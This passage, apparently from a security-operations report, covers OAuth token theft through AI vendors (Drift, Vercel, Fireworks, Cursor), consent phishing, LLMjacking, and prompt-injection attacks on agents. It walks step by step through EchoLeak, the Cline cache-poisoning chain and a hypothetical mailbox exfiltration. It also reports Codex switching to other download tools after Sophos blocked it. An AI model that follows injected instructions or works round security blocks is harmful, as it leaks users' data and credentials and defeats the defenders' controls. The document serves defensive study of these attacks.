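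The pattern around the requests was different. Larsen and colleagues list 20 network addresses, 18 of which were exits from Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Few companies would expect their sales chatbot to connect through Tor. But both addresses in Cloudflare's log belonged to ordinary hosting companies. One was at AWS, where Drift ran, so it may not have seemed unusual.

Programs also usually identify themselves with a short text called a user agent. One of the attacker's user agents was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", and another resembled the name of Salesforce's own command-line tool. These names helped victims search their logs, but an attacker can change them at will.

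The clearest difference was the integration's activity, since a website chatbot has little reason to export all of a company's support cases. To notice this, someone at the company has to know what Drift normally does and receive Salesforce's logs. The logs are necessary because the attacker's traffic went directly to Salesforce and never crossed the victim's network. Cloudflare admits that logs of traffic between two outside services can be hard to capture, but says security teams need them.

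### Revocation and the number of victims

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. Google said the attacks then stopped. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim, three days after the revocation and six days after the export. Revoking a token stops further requests but does not recover data already stolen, so Cloudflare's longest job was finding and replacing the credentials in the stolen tickets.

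Salesloft at first indicated that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration. The attacker had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for companies. Only accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift were accessible, not others at the same company. Google revoked the tokens, switched off the integration and advised all Drift customers to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to CyberScoop, Mandiant also identified a victim that may have been a former Drift customer, which would mean that the connection had remained active after the contract ended.

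Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By September, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact. That count is a minimum, since many companies would not disclose an impact voluntarily. Google's figure probably includes some organisations whose tokens were exposed but whose data the attacker never took.

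### AI vendors as the way in during 2026

The Vercel incident of April 2026 began with the AI Office Suite, a consumer product from Context.ai. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, had signed up for the suite with a work account. The suite's agents could act in a user's other applications, and the employee had granted them "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. It also says that Vercel was not a customer, so a SOC working from a list of approved suppliers would not have found Context.ai on it.

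The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a Lumma Stealer infection at Context.ai in about February. Lumma Stealer is malware that steals credentials. The attacker obtained OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users and used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account and then moved into Vercel's internal systems. In those systems, the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and which often include API keys and database passwords. The attacker got only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive; marking a variable this way prevents anyone from reading it back.

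The incident started as token abuse and turned into an account takeover. Neither company has explained how the attacker got from the token to control of the whole account. A SOC that noticed only the takeover might have reset the employee's password and missed the application that let the attacker in.

Context.ai had found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment in March, hired CrowdStrike to investigate, and informed one customer. It didn't realise until April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens, and it learned this partly from information Vercel supplied. Copying a token doesn't remove or change it, so a vendor can investigate a break-in and still miss the theft. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application, so any Workspace administrator could check whether someone in their organisation had approved it. Vercel thought the wider compromise could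 affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for other companies, found someone misusing its internal credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a timeline compiled from the companies' own notices. The intruder had accessed API keys and tokens that customers had stored with the company. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks later found the intruder had also taken billing information and datasets.

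Three customers have traced incidents to Fireworks: Uber, the workspace company Notion and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. On 7 October, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks to work with its data. Uber's alerts did not fire, and it learned of the theft two days later, when Fireworks told it. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that an attacker obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Notion didn't hear from Fireworks until 2 November. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

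A company's own security expertise offers limited protection against credential abuse through integrations, because the theft happens outside its own systems. In June 2026 an attacker broke into the systems that Klue, a market intelligence company, used to connect to its customers' sales data. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) names the security companies Huntress and Tanium among those affected. At least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026).

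### Consent obtained by deception

In consent phishing, the attacker persuades a user to approve a malicious application. Ruth might get an email inviting her to try a new AI assistant for invoices. The link takes her to her company's real authorization server, where she enters her password and phone code. The consent screen and the token are also genuine, but the application that receives the token belongs to the attacker. Checking for a fake sign-in page doesn't protect her because the page is real, and multi-factor authentication doesn't either because she completes it herself.

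SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes a large campaign in which members of the criminal group ShinyHunters tricked Salesforce users into authorising a malicious version of Data Loader, a tool for moving records in and out of Salesforce. They then used the permissions to take data through Salesforce's normal interfaces, which made the activity look ordinary. Data Loader isn't an AI product, but the method would work just as well with an application that posed as one. It might even work better, because real AI assistants often need to read a person's mail and files, so a long list of permissions would not seem odd.

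SC Media reports that the group later switched to stealing tokens from vendors, including Drift and Klue. This makes sense for an attacker, because deceiving people one company at a time is slow and one vendor may hold tokens for hundreds of companies. In August 2025, however, Google had not yet determined who was behind the Drift thefts. SC Media's figure of up to 700 victims in a year appears to cover both methods, so it doesn't show how many companies were compromised through consent phishing alone.

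Consent phishing leaves better evidence than token theft from a vendor. A stolen token belongs to an application the company already knows, whereas a deceived user creates a new consent record in the audit log. The SOC can also ask the user about the approval. Users can't account for every message their AI assistants send, but they will probably remember approving a new application that morning and can say who asked them to.

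### Secrets left in settings, code and chat histories

Many credentials leak because someone stored them in a convenient place. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains why this is common with MCP, the standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. MCP supports OAuth, but some of the services people want to connect don't, so many MCP tools ask for a long-lived API key instead. Users often put the key in a configuration file in plain text. Any program or person that can read the file can copy the key, and a developer who publishes the file with a project's code exposes the key to the public.

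GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were still valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to write the key directly into the file. According to another GitGuardian page, Google API keys were the most common type of valid secret, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%. A connection string usually contains the database's address, user name and password, which are enough to log in if the database accepts outside connections.

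AI coding tools may add to credential leaks. GitGuardian reports that about 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, roughly twice the usual rate. GitGuardian suggests that inexperienced developers may ignore the tool's warnings or ask it to include a key. The comparison doesn't show that the tool causes the leaks, because its users may differ from other developers.

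Leaked secrets also often remain valid for years. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 64% of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026. The owner has to revoke a leaked key at the service that issued it, because deleting the key from the latest version of a file leaves it in the earlier versions that GitHub keeps and in any copies people have made.

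Chat histories are a newer place for secrets to collect. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a failing connection may paste in the password, or the agent may read it from a file, and the application may then store the whole exchange. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company says that its incident began with an access key that it had issued to Fireworks. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) sets out the chain:

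1. The key opened a read-only store of records from past sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025.
2. Some of the records contained API credentials that nobody had removed.
3. The attacker used these credentials to enter other Cursor systems and steal more information.
4. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to place malicious copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace for add-ons.

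The extension was available for about 11 hours. It tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to a developer's computer remotely, and up to 5,000 developers were exposed, according to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of its users had session records exposed and fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials compromised, but a few working credentials were enough to reach the marketplace. The original key was read-only, which is normally a sensible precaution but offers little protection when the files contain other keys.

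Investigators often can't tell who took a credential by examining the place where it leaked. A public file can have thousands of readers, and the owner of a laptop rarely logs each time a program opens a configuration file. The first useful trace usually appears in the service that accepts the credential, when someone uses it successfully from a new location.

### Stolen keys to AI services

A model provider charges the customer for everything done with the customer's API key, such as the one behind Brennick's assistant. Anyone who steals the key can run the provider's models at the customer's expense or sell the access, which security companies call LLMjacking. This kind of key doesn't normally give access to anyone's mailbox, so the main loss is money, but the thief's misuse of the models will also appear under the customer's account.

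Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have received fraudulent bills for hundreds of thousands of dollars and that these credentials are in demand on underground markets. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) notes that in some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day. At that rate, a key stolen at six on a Friday evening would cost about $260,000 by eight on Monday morning. The typical loss is probably lower, because the cases come from Google's incident-response work, which tends to involve serious attacks. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, so a haulage firm like Brennick is a plausible target.

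Attackers can find many AI service keys in public code. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaks of AI service credentials on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The count doesn't show how many keys were stolen, and many may no longer work. Some of the increase must also be due to more people using AI services.

Thieves also take keys in bulk from companies that store them. Braintrust, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, found suspicious activity in one of its AWS accounts on 4 May 2026 and told customers to replace the keys they used to connect to AI models (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers had been harvesting AI access tokens for LLMjacking. Fireworks also linked its October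 intruder to a group that sells stolen access to language models, although the damage at Uber and Notion was to personal data.

A thief who uses Brennick's key sends requests directly to the model provider, so neither Brennick's network logs nor its laptops show anything. The misuse shows up in the provider's usage records as a sudden rise in volume, requests to models that the firm doesn't use, or activity at hours when the assistant is normally idle. At many companies these records go to whoever pays the bill and not to the SOC, so the accounts department may be the first to notice.

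### A note-taker with wide access

Suppose a sales manager at Brennick connects an AI note-taker to a work account. The note-taker needs only the manager's calendar and meeting audio, but it also requests access to mail and shared files, and the manager approves everything. The vendor joins meetings and writes notes, as its terms describe, and never opens the mail.

This doesn't look like credential abuse, because the vendor is using its token for the purpose the manager agreed to. The objection that Brennick owns the files and never agreed has some force if the firm has a rule against connecting unapproved applications, since the manager then had no authority to give permission. But in that case the manager broke the rule, and the vendor still acted in good faith. If a SOC counted every unapproved application as an attack, its abuse cases would consist largely of employees connecting tools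 for ordinary tasks such as taking meeting notes.

Exposure is a better description. The token could open far more than the task requires, and Brennick now depends on the security of a company it may never have assessed. The Vercel employee's "Allow All" grant was the same kind of exposure until somebody stole the token and it became abuse. Brennick's exposure would also become abuse if the vendor began reading the manager's mail for a purpose outside the agreement. The case is harder to classify if the vendor changes its terms to allow this and sends a notice that nobody reads. The vendor could then claim permission, but Brennick would have good reason to dispute it.

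If the SOC classifies the case as an exposure, it can revoke the token or reduce its scope and ask the manager to use an approved product, without treating the mailbox as stolen. It should also check whether the vendor has reported a breach, because a thief with a copy of the token could have read the mail under the note-taker's name.

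## Prompt injection that uses the access an agent already has

An attacker may be able to exploit an assistant's token without stealing it, because an assistant that follows injected text uses its own token to do what the attacker wants. The incident then involves both prompt injection and credential misuse, and a SOC that looks for only one may miss the other.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A company let its customers run a compiler, which had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer chose the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system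 checked only the compiler's permission.

The compiler was the confused deputy. The remedy in conventional software is to have customers supply their own permission along with the filename. The compiler then uses that permission to open the debugging file, so the attempt to open the billing file fails. This works because the compiler can identify which filename came from the customer. Brennick's assistant can't make the same distinction, because nothing in a tool call shows whether Ruth's request or a stranger's email led to it.

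Prompt injection is only one way to make an agent misuse its access. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. The attacker doesn't have to mislead the model, and a developer can fix the flaw with an ordinary check on the click.

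### Whether a secret leaves

A prompt injection can make an agent give the attacker a secret, such as a password the agent found in a file, which the attacker then uses somewhere else. It can also make the agent do the harmful act itself, such as emailing a customer list to an outside address, without anyone stealing a credential.

If a prompt injection leaks a credential, the later part of the attack looks like the credential thefts at Salesloft Drift's customers. Someone uses a valid credential from an unfamiliar place, which the SOC's existing rules can detect, and replacing the credential shuts the attacker out. The SOC may then stop investigating before it finds the source. An analyst who finds a stolen password will probably look for a phishing email or malware on a laptop. If an assistant actually leaked the password after reading it in a shared file, and someone saves the new password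 in the same file, the assistant can leak that too.

Rules for detecting stolen credentials will not catch an agent that does the harm itself, because the right application is using the token from its usual servers and within its scope. A lack of alerts from these rules is therefore no evidence that the assistant is behaving properly. Replacing the token does not remove the cause either, because the hostile email is still in the inbox and the assistant could read it again as soon as Ruth reconnects the assistant.

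One incident can expose both data and credentials. Suppose the assistant emails out a folder of customer correspondence, and one customer's message contains a password. The SOC would have to deal with a data leak and possibly, days later, an intruder with a valid password. Someone has to read what the assistant sent to find out whether it included credentials.

### The attack on the mail assistant

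In March, Ruth gave the assistant permission to read her mail, read shared files, send mail and keep working while she is away. The table lists the steps of an attack that takes place while she is at her desk.

| Time | Event | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | An email arrives from someone posing as a customer, with hidden instructions for AI assistants | None, since anyone can email Ruth |
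| 11:05 | Ruth asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail | Her own right to use the assistant |
| 11:05 | The assistant retrieves 14 messages, including the hostile one | Read mail |
| 11:05 | The model follows the hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the shared files for the customer price list and opens it | Read shared files |
| 11:06 | The assistant emails the price list to an outside address | Send mail |
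| 11:06 | Ruth receives an accurate summary of her mail | None beyond those above |

Ruth's request needed only the permission to read mail. She had granted the other two permissions so that the assistant could look up payment terms and reply to customers, and they stayed available during this task. The file store and the mail service accepted the token because each action was within the token's scope, and neither service had access to Ruth's request, which was only for a summary.

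The assistant's permission to work while Ruth is away made no difference this time. It would matter if the email arrived overnight and the assistant read it while preparing her seven o'clock summary, because nobody at Brennick would be using the assistant when the price list was sent out.

Removing one permission would change the attack. An assistant that can't send mail could still find the price list but would need another way to get it out, while one that can't read shared files could still forward the contents of Ruth's inbox. Because Ruth is an accounts clerk, those emails may be just as valuable as the price list.

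A small change to the attack could make it end in credential theft. Suppose the hidden instructions ask for login details and the search finds a setup guide containing the password to Brennick's delivery-tracking system. The assistant uses the same permissions in the same order as before. That evening someone signs in to the tracking system from a hosting company abroad, which is the first event that a rule for stolen credentials could catch.

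### Demonstrations by researchers

The best-known demonstration of such an attack on a widely used product is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail, documents and chats. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email contained instructions worded as if they were for the human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injections.
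2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email, along with internal material, because it seemed relevant to the question.
3. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive data from its context into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker. The request went by way of one of Microsoft's own services, which the browser was set to trust.

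The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The company said the flaw had not affected any customers.

In EchoLeak, the data left because the application displayed Copilot's answer. The attack stole no credential and did not need Copilot to send an email. Anyone assessing Copilot from its list of permissions could have concluded that it had no way to send data to a stranger. Likewise, removing the Brennick assistant's permission to send mail would help only if the assistant also cannot display images from outside addresses.

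Coding agents have a similar weakness. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden injections in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects, can make these agents access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. The danger depends on how much more the developer can read than the attacker. Suppose a contractor can write in one project and a senior developer can read ten. If the developer's agent follows text that the contractor planted, the contractor could get data from the other nine. Each access would appear under the developer's name and fall within the developer's permissions.

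### The attack on Cline

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, had real victims and is unusually well documented. The company, the researcher who found the weakness and an outside investigator all published accounts.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job on GitHub in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue (a bug report or request) and wrote a first response. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger the job and that Claude could run commands on the machine running the job. The job pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions.

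The job seemed to have little access. It could read the code, which was public anyway, and write to issues. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, notes that the only secret directly exposed to it was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. But the job shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The publishing job held the tokens for releasing Cline to the public. An attacker could therefore go from an issue title to those tokens:

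1. The title persuades Claude to install a software package, and the package contains the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the shared cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts altered files in their place.
3. The publishing job runs overnight, loads the altered files and so runs the attacker's code.
4. That code copies the publishing tokens and sends them to the attacker.

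Claude ran one installation command but never had the tokens. The rest of the attack used conventional techniques. Claude had no chance to examine the package's code before it ran. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude followed the instructions in the injected title every time.

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026, wrote again three times and received no substantive reply. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes, but someone else had already used the weakness. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own had opened the issue on 28 January and closed it about five minutes later. The issue's title contained an injection copied from the tests in Khan's publicly visible test copy.

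Cline began replacing its tokens on 9 February but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The management page showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan and said they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced everything. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

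The evidence that prompt injection started the attack is strong but indirect. When Khan published, several of Cline's nightly jobs had already failed in a way typical of Khan's cache-poisoning tool, but Khan wasn't sure that the intruder had come in through the issue job. Bargury's recovered issue makes that route much more likely. The attacker's scripts are gone, so nobody outside can check exactly what they did. Cline confirms the weakness and the use of the token but doesn't explain how the person who used it got it.

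The accounts also disagree about how serious the attack was. Cline calls the effect on users low, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. Bargury objects to that rating, although he thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point. Both positions are reasonable, because Cline is rating the actual harm and Bargury is considering the potential harm. Someone with that token could have put malware on thousands of developers' computers. A SOC should probably rate such an incident by the access the attacker gained, since the next person to use the same route may do more harm.

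### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an AI tool belonging to Binance was part of their route. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes Binance's report of 3 November at length, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives a similar sequence (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars):

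- **June.** An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team.
- **September.** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, took part in a fake interview and downloaded an "assignment" that contained malware onto a work computer.
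- **20 October.** From that computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third one. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying software.
- **29 October.** The attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own software and began emptying the wallets. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

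Neither account mentions prompt injection. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, which could mean that the attackers planted text for the tool to read, typed requests as the second engineer (whose computer they controlled), or exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could do more than it should have, but this doesn't show how the attackers directed it. Until Binance explains that step, it would be wrong to count the theft as a case of prompt injection.

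The tool may still have been a confused deputy. If it could make changes on colleagues' computers and the second engineer could not, the attackers gained access through the tool's privileges, regardless of how they instructed it. If the engineer already had that access, the tool only saved the attackers some work.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the tool the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes everything else as classic: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal says security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have rarely asked what hackers can do with companies' own AI tools. He calls this the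 first large incident in which that question appears in the public record. The same question arose eight months earlier, on a far smaller scale, in the attack on Cline.

If Segal is right, most of the chances to stop the theft had nothing to do with AI. A SOC could have caught the malware on the second engineer's computer or the unusual use of the deployment token. The AI tool matters because it may have connected computers that a defender would have treated as separate.

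### Where OWASP and MITRE place such an incident

A SOC usually labels an incident so that it can find similar ones later and compare findings with other organisations. The relevant labels here come from OWASP and MITRE. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks, one for applications built on language models and another for agents. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against organisations, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

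The table maps the attack on Brennick to OWASP's 2025 list for language models, its December 2025 list for agents, and the late 2025 versions of MITRE's catalogues. MITRE revises both regularly, so a SOC should note which versions it used.

| Event | OWASP | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the hidden text | Prompt Injection; Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | No matching technique |
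| The assistant opens the price list | Excessive Agency; Tool Misuse and Exploitation | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Data from Information Repositories |
| The assistant emails it out | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | A technique under Exfiltration |
| In the other version, someone signs in with the stolen password | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Valid Accounts | Valid Accounts |

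OWASP's lists are mainly for people who build applications. They rank prompt injection first, as David C notes, but their entries describe weaknesses, and one attack can involve several. "Excessive Agency" means the assistant had more permissions or freedom than its task required. That finding is useful to whoever configures Brennick's assistant, but it gives little information about what the attacker did.

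ATLAS fits the attack best because it has entries for both the injection and the agent's use of its tools. However, many SOCs have organised their rules and reports around ATT&CK for years, so an ATLAS label may not match anything in their existing tools.

ATT&CK covers the ordinary parts of the attack well but leaves out the cause. Valid Accounts doesn't fill the gap, even though the assistant used a valid account, because that technique is for attackers who have obtained an account's credentials. ATT&CK's technique for application tokens likewise concerns stolen ones. Nobody obtained credentials or stole a token when the assistant emailed the price list, so either label would lead the next analyst to look for a theft that didn't happen. In the version with the stolen password, Valid Accounts is correct, but only from the evening sign-in onwards.

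### One category, two or a chain

The simplest record has one category, prompt injection. Each incident then counts once, so the yearly totals add up, and the label identifies the cause to fix. This simplicity is very useful to a six-person SOC like Brennick's, but the label doesn't show whether a secret leaked. If Cline had filed its incident under prompt injection alone, the record could have looked complete once the job was removed, even though someone else still had a working publishing token.

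Some SOCs might instead use credential abuse as the only category because they already have a procedure for it. That procedure starts with resetting passwords and looking for unfamiliar sign-ins, which would do very little against the attack on Ruth's assistant.

The SOC has good reason to record both labels. Ruth never authorised the assistant to send a stranger the price list, so the incident meets the definition of credential abuse even though nobody stole a credential. Using both labels also alerts the people who run the assistant and the people who manage access. However, the attacks on Brennick and Cline would get the same labels, although only Cline lost a token. The SOC would also count each incident with both labels twice unless its reports allowed for the overlap.

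A chain records the events in order, with the evidence for each. Cline's would run from the issue title to the injection, the attacker's code, the altered cache, the stolen token and the unauthorised release. The chain shows where the incident changed from an AI problem into a stolen-credential problem, and which step each fix addresses. It can also record gaps in the evidence. Binance's chain would list the AI tool with the method marked as unknown, whereas an analyst who had to choose a single category would have to guess.

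Chains take time to write, and they need evidence that many companies don't have. If nobody kept a record of the assistant's tool calls, Brennick's chain might contain only an incoming email, an outgoing email and a guess about what connected them. Analysts who triage hundreds of alerts can't write a chain for each one, and most of those alerts will be false.

The best compromise is probably to give each alert a single provisional label and each confirmed incident a chain. In its yearly totals, the SOC can count each chain once, under the earliest step the SOC has established, which would be prompt injection for Cline and the tampered download for Binance. Every chain should also record whether a secret left the organisation, because if one did, the SOC has to look for someone using it. The SOC should assume that one did until somebody has read everything the agent sent out.

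## Why these attacks are hard to tell from normal activity

A SOC can reconstruct an incident only after somebody notices it, and attacks through AI applications are easy to overlook. Security companies often call them indistinguishable from normal activity, a word that runs together three claims:

- The text of an injection resembles ordinary writing.
- The actions of a hijacked agent resemble an agent's ordinary work, which itself often resembles an intrusion.
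- The identity in the log belongs to a legitimate user or integration.

These claims are true to different degrees, and comparing a harmless event with a hostile one shows how far each of them holds.

### Text that reads like office mail

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email follows up on a meeting about a restructuring and asks the reader to review an employee's details, finalise job descriptions and check the budget with finance. Further down, it says the reader's assistant is fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and should submit the employee's name and address to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time.

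Without the paragraphs about the assistant, this email could have come from any HR department. A person who saw both versions could easily pick out the hostile one, since colleagues seldom write to each other about what their software is authorised to do. But an attacker can leave such wording out. Suppose Ruth Calder asks her assistant to deal with the morning's customer requests, and one email asks for the current price list to be sent to a new purchasing manager at a certain address. The email would read the same whether it was a routine request from the customer or an attack by an impostor. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

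Detectors also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. A prompt-injection detector is usually a small model that scores text before the agent receives it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave a public detector called PIGuard the message "Password updated.", which a simulated bank returns after a password change. PIGuard scored it 1.00, the highest possible score. Liu tested fifteen detectors on harmless tool results like this one, and their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Because one alarm is enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

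A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the same results, and it caught 82% of AgentDojo's injections at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. So PIGuard flagged the password message because it was poorly prepared for the short, structured text that tools return, not because the message closely resembles an attack.

Harmless text that gives technical instructions or discusses security is a common cause of false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) categorised a sample of false alarms and found that 30% were technical instructions and 26% were discussions of security or software platforms. A SOC's own emails about prompt injection could well cause false alarms too.

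*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined attacks that three released detectors missed. The detectors rated these attacks harmless with at least 99% confidence on average. They reacted mainly to harmful subject matter, such as a scam, and much less to instructions, so an injection in harmless-sounding language could get through. Lowering the alarm threshold slightly won't catch these attacks, because their scores are far below it.

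### Actions that fit the job

On Brennick's ordinary day, the assistant found a signed delivery note in the shared files and emailed it to a customer. In the attack on Ruth's assistant, it found the price list and emailed it to an outsider. Both times, a log of tool calls would show a file search, an opened file and an email to an outside address, all with the same token.

The two events differ in the document, the recipient and what Ruth had asked for. The document and the recipient are weak clues, because a haulage firm often sends prices to people it hasn't dealt with before. Ruth's request is a much better clue, because she had asked the assistant to answer the customer in one case and only to summarise her mail in the other. But neither the file store nor the mail service receives her request, so an analyst working from their logs can't use this clue.

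A SOC can't easily solve this by learning an agent's normal behaviour, because that behaviour changes with the agent's instructions. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, consider coding agents closer to human users than to conventional software in this respect. They also recorded the operating-system activity of three coding agents. In one session, the agent ran five commands in ten seconds and the system logged 64 program launches, while the developer saw a single reply.

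### Ordinary agent work that looks like an intrusion

Coding agents set off many security alarms when no attack is under way. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines activity that AI agents started and a Sophos rule blocked during one week in June 2026. The data come from Windows machines running the company's endpoint detection software, which flags or blocks suspicious behaviour by programs. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the rule hits were for credential access, such as reading stored passwords, and 28.8% were for execution, which means running code in ways that attackers often do. Counting by machine prevents one agent that trips the same rule hundreds of times from dominating the figures.

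The largest share of the credential hits, 42.6%, came from a rule that detects programs using a Windows function to decrypt credentials saved in a browser. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was controlling a browser with GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills. The skill decrypted the browser's data so that the agent could work in a browser session. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the rule was right to fire, because it exists to stop programs from decrypting browser credentials.

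Hernández and Lo Prete describe a hostile counterpart, an attack on the Cursor code editor that the security company Backslash Security documented. A malicious MCP server gave Cursor's agent an injected instruction, and the agent ran a command that sent the credentials in its configuration file to the attacker. In both cases a coding agent started a command that read stored secrets with the developer's own permissions, so a rule that checks only for the read can't tell them apart. The outgoing connection is a better clue, but only if the SOC knows the destination, because coding agents routinely send the results of their commands to a model provider.

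Another case from the same week involves certutil, the Windows program that set off the alert at Brennick. Certutil can also download files, and attackers often use it for this because it is already on the machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wanted to install Python:

| Time | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download the installer with certutil | Sophos blocked it |
| 06:47:36 | The same download, saved to a different place | Sophos blocked it |
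| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with certutil | Sophos blocked them |
| 06:57:47 | The same download with bitsadmin, another Windows program | Sophos blocked it |

The file came from python.org, the official source, and nobody had told the agent to use either program. Sophos points out that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script. Coding agents now do this routinely, because they keep trying alternatives until something works.

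In one case Sophos couldn't explain, Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, a common way for malware to survive a restart. The filename suggested a file-conversion application, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents.

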